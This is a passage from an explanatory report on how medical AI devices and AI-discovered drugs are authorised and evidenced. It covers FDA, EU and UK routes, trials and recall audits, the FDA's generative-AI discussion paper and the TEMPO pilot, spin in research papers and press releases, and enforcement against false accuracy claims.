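The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so the chain can be long. Alshahrani cites research showing that many cleared AI devices descend in this way from devices that contained no AI. A De Novo device can also serve as a predicate. Each De Novo decision creates a new category of device, and the categories from 22 of the 40 decisions have been used for 181 later 510(k) clearances. The FDA can set testing requirements for later devices in a new category, but a trial of the first device doesn't test the later ones.

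Strictly speaking, only the 21 entries that went through premarket approval are "FDA-approved". A company that uses the phrase for a cleared device overstates what the FDA decided.

Each of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list is one authorisation, so a new version of a product can appear as a new entry, and Alshahrani estimates that the list covers 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, not programs that diagnose anything. Three quarters of all entries are in radiology. New entries rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and the FDA says the list is incomplete.

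### IDx-DR, a device with a proper trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through the De Novo route. The software analyses photographs of the retina to detect whether a person with diabetes has more than mild eye disease. No doctor looks at the photographs, so its mistakes could go unnoticed.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic eye disease in a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The developers froze the software before the trial and set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Ordinary clinic staff took the eye photographs it analysed, after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre decided who had the disease, using more detailed photographs and scans that were not given to the software.

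| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by IDx-DR | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared by IDx-DR | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The device's sensitivity was 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4% and its specificity was 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5%, so it met both targets. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that were correct, was 173 ÷ 238, or 73%. In a clinic where only one patient in ten had the disease, that share would be about 48%.

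The software gave a result for 96% of patients with complete reference results, but Google's system rejected 21% of the photographs that nurses took in Thai clinics. Testing a device with the staff who will use it reveals this kind of problem before launch.

The trial measured accuracy and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients were better off. A later, small randomised trial in 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) compared offering the AI examination at their diabetes clinic with the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while only 22% of those referred had an eye examination. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see a specialist. No trial has shown that the device prevents blindness.

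### How much evidence other devices have

Few AI devices have a trial like this behind them. One audit covered the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used its data:

| Study of how the device performs in a clinical setting | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
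| Reported | 505 (56%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| None done | 218 (24%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 (20%) | 13 (7.2%) |

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 2% were randomised. If those percentages refer to the 505 devices with a reported study, about 40 devices had a prospective study and about 10 had a randomised one.

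Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three of those trials had a patient outcome as the primary endpoint. Another 28 measured accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured steps in care, such as how quickly staff worked.

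The "3" in that title is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they missed any that the summaries don't mention. They credit radiology with only three trials and list none conducted in a single country outside the United States. That leaves out MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, although its software, Transpara, has FDA clearance. The count is better evidence of how rarely companies rely on trials for authorisation than of how many trials exist. As with the CE certificate, companies may also have given the regulator data they never published.

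*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA (6.3%) had later been recalled, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were caused by diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The FDA also counts the correction of a fault, for example with a software update, as a recall, so a recalled device may stay on the market.

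Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, but they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. This weakens the result, because scanners can break in more ways than programs can, and their makers may also be less likely to run clinical studies. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware had been recalled, against 2.1% of pure software. After adjusting for this difference, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with no information about studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, with a range from 16% lower to 252% higher, and found that hardware was a much stronger predictor.

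### Software that needs no authorisation

Some medical software never goes to the FDA. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, says that software which supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as records and guidelines.
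- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

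A chatbot that reads a doctor's notes, suggests one diagnosis and shows its sources may now reach American hospitals without any review, while a program that reads the same patient's X-ray needs authorisation. The last condition, that doctors can check the basis for the advice, is the hardest to judge. A doctor can check a quoted guideline, but a language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Urgent alerts also tend to fail this condition because staff have no time to check them. Even so, the original Epic sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

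Software the FDA does not oversee may be excellent, but its maker has not had to prove that to a regulator. Hospitals that buy it have to check it themselves.

### Pre-agreed update plans

The maker of an authorised AI device must normally submit a new application before making a significant change. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without another application.

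For example, a company might plan to retrain a chest X-ray program on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the company to release the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test cases were no lower than before. A plan to make the program diagnose a different disease would not qualify, because that would change the device's intended use.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed updates to an AI device without a new FDA submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. By 2025, 10.2% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA approves the plan's method for testing updates but may never see the results, so anyone reading an accuracy figure for the device should check which version it describes.

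### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Update plans suit a program whose changes are predictable. Devices built on large language models are harder to cover with such plans, because they can answer the same question in different ways and often depend on another company's model. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate these devices. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

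The paper suggests judging a device's risk on two axes. One is how independently it acts, which has four levels according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Shows a health risk score |
| Directs someone to act | Tells a nurse to send a patient to hospital |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Delivers therapy sessions that a clinician reviews |
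| Acts alone | Prescribes a medicine |

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. A chatbot that reminds people to stretch could act alone and still carry little risk, while a program that only gives information about chest pain could be dangerous if wrong. The FDA would ask for more evidence as risk rises on either axis. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able to spot mistakes. The British experiment in which members of the public used chatbots supports this concern.

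*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI tools count as devices, how the two axes relate to the three existing classes, or how much evidence each combination would need.

To gather the evidence, the FDA proposes something like the way doctors qualify. Medical students pass exams, then work under supervision, and doctors face further checks during their careers. A device would likewise take standard tests of its knowledge, safety and reasoning, which the paper calls benchmarking. It would then go through "clinical confirmation", which could mean any of the following:

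- testing it on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside normal care
- having it talk to actors who play patients
- asking independent clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

After launch, the maker would keep monitoring it.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam is useful partly because people who pass it also tend to have skills it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. A language model can score much higher and still lack some of those skills. Benchmark scores have been a poor guide to how well people do with a chatbot's help, so the proposal's value depends mostly on what kind of clinical confirmation the FDA requires. Giese (2026) explains in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that testing on past data cannot work for a conversation because each reply changes what the patient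 says next.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises companies on device rules, notes that the agency has allowed this in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice. Monitoring can show how often a device visibly fails, but it is less good at showing whether patients do better than they would have without the device, because there is usually no comparison group.

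The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but wanted the FDA to refine them. It warned that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that developers should be responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Some lawyers questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

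Formal rules may not come soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance. However, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Devices that reach patients before authorisation

While it considers those rules, the FDA is already letting a few companies offer devices to patients without authorisation. The pilot, called TEMPO, covers digital health devices, some of which use generative AI. The FDA's question-and-answer page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, sets out the terms. The device must be for certain long-term conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must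 not pose a serious risk. The exemption applies only to care within a new Medicare payment scheme called ACCESS. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care.

Companies in the pilot must collect data on patients' results and are expected to apply for authorisation later. In the meantime, the FDA may agree not to enforce several requirements, which can include its rules on informed consent and review by an ethics board.

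The FDA named the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. By September there were four, including Limbic, whose device Unpacked treats depression by telephone. Giese describes Unpacked as the first generative AI device in the United States to do substantial clinical work with the FDA's knowledge. An AI voice delivers 20-minute sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the company's clinicians review them. People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or dementia are among those who may not use it.

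Limbic has published more evidence than the others. In a randomised study, 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood each had one session with a human therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's safety and reasoning software around it. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, against 3.2 for the plain models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The four language models used in the study varied in quality on their own but performed about equally well with Limbic's software, which suggests that the company could replace the model without much loss.

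This study carefully assessed how good a session looks to experts, but it did not measure whether anyone's depression improved, and the volunteers were not patients in a course of treatment. The safety software's detector for messages that suggest a risk of suicide or harm to others had an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages, though other checks and human supervision may catch some of those.

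In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Applicants need only support a "reasonable expectation" of benefit. Giese, whose firm helps companies through FDA review, interprets Limbic's selection more broadly and takes it to mean that the agency found enough clinical evidence to put the device on the market.

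The pilot may also fail to supply the missing proof. People tend to seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever the treatment. If 40% of a device's users recover, only a comparison with similar people who didn't use it can show how many would have recovered anyway. The FDA asks companies for performance goals and a statistical plan, but does not require a control group. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the agency may legally exempt the devices in a pilot while similar devices outside it still need authorisation.

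### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, national governments appoint private organisations called notified bodies, which check most medical devices and issue the CE certificate. The Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, puts most diagnostic and decision-support software in class IIa or higher, so the software's maker cannot certify it alone. Software goes into a higher class if a mistake could cause serious harm. Some devices certified under the older, looser rules may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

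The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence for its device, but the regulation does not generally require a randomised trial. Outsiders also see less than in the United States, where the FDA publishes a short summary for most devices it clears. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class. This helps explain why Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for a third of certified radiology products. Europe was quick to certify a language model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Prof. Valmed, which answers clinicians' questions from a curated set of guidelines and papers, was certified as a class IIb device in 2025.

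The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. They will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep records of how the system operates and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to August 2028. The act does not require makers to show that patients do better with the device.

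Great Britain still uses rules from 2002, based on older European law, and also accepts devices with a CE certificate. The British rules put much decision-support software in the lowest class, class I, where the maker can declare that it complies without an outside check. Babylon's symptom checker was a class I device. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move more software into higher classes, and since June 2025 it has required makers to monitor their devices more closely after launch. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the health service on whether a product is worth its cost, which for many devices is a harder test than getting onto the market.

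### What drugs must prove

Regulators do not make approval easier for a drug because AI helped to find it. The FDA reviews how a company makes the drug, its animal safety tests and its human trials. How chemists found the molecule has almost no bearing on the decision. An approval of zasocitinib would therefore be good evidence that the drug works, but not that AI made the discovery faster or better.

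American law requires "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two successful "pivotal" trials, although it often accepted one for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. Supporting evidence might be a related trial or data showing that the drug acts on the disease as intended.

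Suppose 100 drugs reach phase 3 and 40 of them work. Each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring one that doesn't.

| | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless drugs as a share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial required | 36 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Two trials required | 32.4 | 0.04 | 0.1% |

Requiring a second trial nearly eliminates false positives, but it also loses about four good drugs and takes more time and money. With only one trial, much depends on the quality of the supporting evidence, and it is harder to tell whether the result would hold in other hospitals. Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, is in a single phase 3 trial, while zasocitinib has succeeded in two large ones.

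A drug can be approved without being better than existing treatments. Regulators judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the company can often compare it with a placebo. An approved drug may therefore fall well short of the definition of a breakthrough given at the start of this report.

For serious diseases with few good treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 (43%). The other 26 were not all failures, since some trials were unfinished and others measured only another surrogate. Several AI-designed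 cancer drugs have been reported to shrink tumours in small groups of patients. If one of them gets accelerated approval, proof that it helps patients may still be years away.

### Rules for evidence that AI produces

Regulators look closely when AI produces part of the evidence for a drug, for example by selecting patients for a trial or measuring its results. Under guidance the FDA proposed in January 2025, a company would state the exact question the model is meant to answer, then assess the risk based on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The riskier the use, the more the company would have to do to show that the model is reliable. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery.

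The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a similar position in a 2024 paper. It considers AI in early discovery low-risk, since later tests will expose a bad molecule, but expects more care if the results form part of the evidence for approval. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

In trials of treatments for a severe form of fatty liver disease, pathologists often disagree about how to score liver biopsies. A program called AIM-MASH helps them score the samples more consistently. The EMA accepted it for use in trials in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December. These decisions allow a drug company to use the program to measure a trial's endpoint, but they don't show that any drug works or that the program helps doctors treat patients.

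### "Breakthrough", "Fast Track" and "Orphan"

The FDA also gives some drugs and devices a special status while they are in development. Companies announce these designations prominently, and the names can sound like approvals.

| Designation | What the company must show | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan drug | The disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, and there is a scientific reason to think the drug may help | Tax credits, and seven years without direct competition if approved |
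| Fast Track | The disease is serious, and early data, sometimes only from animals, suggest the drug could meet an unmet need | More meetings with the FDA, and the option to submit an application in parts |
| Breakthrough Therapy | Early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments | Intensive advice from senior FDA staff, plus the benefits of Fast Track |
| Breakthrough Device | A reasonable expectation that the device could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or severely disabling disease more effectively | More contact with the FDA and a faster review |

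Breakthrough Therapy is the most demanding drug designation because it requires data from patients, but a small trial can be enough. Hwang and colleagues (2018) compared cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2017 with and without the designation. They found no significant difference in how often tumours shrank or in how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. Drugs with the designation were developed faster, which is its purpose.

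AI drug companies have obtained several regulatory designations, including orphan status, which depends mainly on how rare the disease is. Recursion's REC-994 had orphan status before the company dropped the drug for lack of benefit. Insilico announced orphan status for rentosertib in 2023, two years before it published any results showing how patients' lungs had responded. Between 1983 and 2022 the FDA granted 6,340 orphan designations, of which 882 had led to an approval, according to Fermaglich and Miller (2023).

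## Audits of how AI medical research is reported and promoted

Regulators rule on products, but most claims about medical AI reach doctors and patients through journal papers, press releases and the news. Several research groups have audited the papers by collecting the studies on a subject, asking the same questions about each one, and comparing its conclusions with what it tested. An audit shows how often claims go beyond the evidence, but it can't show that a particular claim is false, because a badly designed study may still reach the right answer.

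### Claims that AI matches doctors

In the best-known audit, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), Nagendran, Chen and colleagues searched for studies published between 2010 and June 2019 that compared expert clinicians with scan-reading software based on deep learning, the method most such software uses. They found 81 non-randomised studies.

| | Studies (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Researchers claimed in the abstract that AI was at least as good as clinicians | 61 |
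| High risk of bias | 58 |
| Researchers called for prospective studies or trials | 31 |
| Prospective | 9 |
| Tested in a working clinic | 6 |
| Data open to others | 4 |

At least 52 of the 61 claims rested on cases collected beforehand, since only nine of the 81 studies were prospective. At least 38 of the claims came from studies rated at high risk of bias, because just 23 studies avoided that rating. The typical study compared the software with only four experts. In seven papers the researchers wrote that doctors could start using the software, but only two of these papers reported a prospective test in a clinic.

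Companies were not the main source of these claims. Academic funders paid for 47 of the studies and companies for nine.

By 2019 only two randomised trials of deep learning in imaging had reported results. One was a colonoscopy trial in which the software found more polyps. The other tested a program that diagnoses cataracts and recommends treatment, in 350 children at Chinese eye clinics. In an earlier study without randomisation, the program's diagnoses had been 98% accurate and its treatment advice 93%. In the trial these figures fell to 87% and 71%, compared with 99% and 97% for senior consultants. The program took 2.8 minutes, against 8.5 for the consultants, and patients were slightly happier with it.

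Some of the 61 claims were probably right all the same. Software that reads mammograms later did well in the much larger MASAI trial.

### Overstated conclusions

In studies of medical papers, "spin" means reporting that makes results look better than they are without stating anything false. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, looked for spin in 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on machine-learning models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. In 21 abstracts, the papers' researchers recommended their model for daily practice, and 20 of those models had no external validation. Of the 71 abstracts that reported how well a model ranked patients, 53 gave no margin of error.

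Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, read 62 cancer papers from 2019. They searched for words such as "excellent", "perfect" and "novel", then judged from the context whether the evidence justified them. They found wording that was too strong in 35 papers (56%). That count depends partly on their judgement, since there was no agreed method for detecting spin in such papers.

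Their other findings are harder to dispute. In 15 papers the results did not match the methods, usually because the researchers had added analyses they never mentioned planning. One team planned five models and reported two. Leaving out the weaker models inflates a result, as reporting the best of many cut-offs does. Readers can't detect this without the original plan, which none of the 62 papers referred to.

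Spin may be no more common in AI research than in neighbouring fields. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* found possible or probable spin in 45% of 663 abstracts of psychiatric trials and meta-analyses. The methods differ too much for a close comparison with the figure for AI research, but both are near one half.

### Whether newer studies are better

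Audits of language models in medicine have mostly asked whether researchers tested them on real patients' records or on exam questions and invented cases.

| Subject | Studies | Used real patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare tasks (*JAMA*, 2025) | 519 | 5% |
| Clinical medicine, up to September 2025 | 4,609 | 23% |
| Eye care (2025) | 187 | 24% |
| Infectious disease (2026) | 31 | 32% |

The first row comes from a review by Bedi and colleagues. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) calls its result one of the more consequential findings about how clinical AI is evaluated. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that almost all the studies in the review measured accuracy, but only 15.8% looked at fairness and 1.2% at calibration. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether it is right about 80% of the time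 when it gives 80% confidence. A doctor needs to know this before relying on the model. The second row is from Chen and colleagues, who also found that at least a quarter of studies had fewer than 30 cases or participants, too few to measure accuracy precisely.

The share using real data seems to have risen, although the reviewers sorted papers differently and the last two rows each cover a single specialty. In another 26% of the papers in the eye-care review, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, the source of the cases was unclear. Most studies covered in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* asked the model each question only once, so a lucky answer counted as much as a reliable one.

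Comparison groups may have grown too. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, found that researchers compared each model with a mean of 12 clinicians, three times the typical number in 2020. But that mean includes one study with 109 clinicians, and the review only counted models that had passed external validation.

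The clearest improvement is in the number of randomised trials. A review in late 2024 found five published trials of language models in healthcare. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) counted 73 trials of generative AI by April 2026, nearly all of them testing language models. Half had 100 participants or fewer, which is enough to detect a large change in test scores but far too few to detect a change in how often patients recover. Researchers now run much better studies than they did in 2019, but their reports often leave out what a reader needs to judge them.

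### What the reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper must state. Experts agree on them by voting in several rounds, and many journals ask researchers to follow them. Each stage of testing a diagnostic tool has its own checklist.

| Guideline | Covers | One thing researchers must report | Weak claim this would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building and testing prediction models | How and when they measured each input | A sepsis model "predicts" sepsis using antibiotic orders, which doctors write once they suspect it |
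| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy studies | Whether the disease was as common in the test cases as it will be in use | A screening test is "90% accurate" on a set in which half the people are ill |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First use in live care | The intended users and how the tool fits into care | An app for patients "works" in a pilot in which nurses typed in the symptoms |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version of the software tested | A company advertises its new version with a trial of the old one |

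*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, some with several parts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in the older checklist for accuracy studies. Under the guideline, researchers should also distinguish cut-offs they fixed in advance from those they chose after seeing the results. Most of the COVID-19 imaging papers did not make this distinction.

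A reporting checklist shows readers more about a study but doesn't improve the study itself. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality, since a paper can describe a poor design perfectly. But an honest answer, or a missing one, shows readers where to look. One team left nine entries blank in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a test based on sound recordings, including how it decided on the sample size, whether it analysed the errors, and where it registered the study.

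### How well researchers follow them

Reviews that score papers against the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist reach very different totals. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) found that machine-learning studies met 28% of the items on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD list. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) reported an average of 60% across 28 studies of sexual health and cancer. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026) found that the typical study of treatment for oesophageal cancer met 65%, but only 23% of those studies shared their code. The COVID-19 papers' low score is partly explained by timing, since many were written in the rush of the pandemic, before TRIPOD+AI existed.

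In an item-by-item audit by Ko and colleagues, trials of generative AI most often missed the CONSORT-AI items that matter most for judging the software. Reporting had looked better in an earlier audit of 65 AI trials that they cite, where the typical report met 90% of the items.

| What the report should state | Reports that did so fully |
|---|---|
| How the researchers looked for the AI's errors and what they found | 27 of 74 |
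| How people handled the AI's inputs, and the skill this needed | 25 of 74 |
| Which version of the AI they used | 17 of 74 |
| What they did with poor or missing input | 0 of 72 |

The scoring was strict, and a report that named the model but did not say whether it had changed during the trial got only partial credit. Some items, such as minimum picture quality, fit chatbots badly because the experts behind CONSORT-AI had image-reading software in mind. Ko and colleagues want to add items such as the standing instructions given to the model and the settings that control how much its answers vary, because nobody can repeat a trial without these details.

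Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine did better on data sharing and on describing how people worked with the AI, but they still had most of the technical gaps.

### From the paper to the headline

Few people read the papers, so it matters whether claims change before they reach the public. Sumner and colleagues (2014, *BMJ*) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed.

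| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | If the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a mere association | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, as the last column shows, but much of it was already in the universities' press releases, which the scientists had usually approved. The study could not prove that the press releases caused the news stories' mistakes, because reporters may also have interviewed enthusiastic scientists. It found little sign that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

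Spin in press releases often starts in the paper's abstract. Yavchitz and colleagues (2012) found spin in 47% of 70 press releases about randomised trials, and the main factor associated with it was spin in the conclusion of the paper's abstract. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials and rated a treatment as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin.

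Nagendran and colleagues quote a headline that was exaggerated in stages: "AI is better at diagnosing skin cancer than your doctor, study finds". In the 2018 study behind it, 58 dermatologists assessed 100 magnified images of moles and melanomas. When the software was set to catch 86.6% of melanomas, the same share as the dermatologists, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless moles. The researchers concluded that it had outperformed most of the dermatologists. The press release dropped "most" and changed melanoma to skin cancer in general. The headline then replaced dermatologists looking at images with "your doctor", who can examine the skin and ask how long the mole has been there. After the MASAI trial, the claim that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% also passed through a university and a company before it reached the news.

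### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

Ten years later, it is clear the advice was wrong. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024.

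Employment figures show that hospitals still need radiologists, but they don't measure the other half of Hinton's claim, that software would read scans as well as radiologists do. On some tasks it now does. The mistake was to treat reading images as the whole job. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and much of the rest talking to colleagues and patients, supervising scans and teaching. Demand for scans also kept rising. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

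Geoffrey Hinton may yet prove right about the direction of change, since radiologists in the MASAI trial did 44% fewer readings with AI. But predicting what software will be able to do is different from predicting how many doctors a hospital will need, which is the forecast that affects patients. Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school in the United States, so today's shortage would be worse if hospitals had followed his 2016 advice to stop training them. Companies' own forecasts have also slipped, including Isomorphic Labs' dates for its first human trials.

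### Enforcement against false accuracy claims

Consumer-protection laws against misleading advertising also cover medical software. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, who claimed the apps could assess melanoma risk from a photograph. Those who settled had to stop making such claims unless they had tested them in people.

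The first such case over generative AI in healthcare concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Its software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patients' records in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported. A hallucination is a statement the model made up. The two figures are equal.

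If reviewers check N summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. A company's reported rate also depends on what it counts as severe, which a hospital can't tell from the percentage.

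The attorney general's office concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had not misstated its error rate. It paid no penalty, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Under the agreement, Pieces must tell customers how it defines and calculates any such figure, or have an independent auditor confirm it. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the figures were false. The state did not publish a better estimate.

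Cases like these are rare, and they concern what sellers tell customers. Journal editors normally deal with overstated conclusions in papers, and they took more than four years to retract the cancer microbiome paper.

### The cost of too much caution

Demanding proof also harms patients if a tool saves lives, because some patients it could have saved die while researchers are still testing it. Nobody can identify these patients afterwards, but the victims of a harmful tool can be named, so regulators and hospitals have a reason to be too strict.

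A single standard of proof for new drugs can be too cautious for one disease and too lax for another. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least total harm, counting the harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. They found that the best threshold was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

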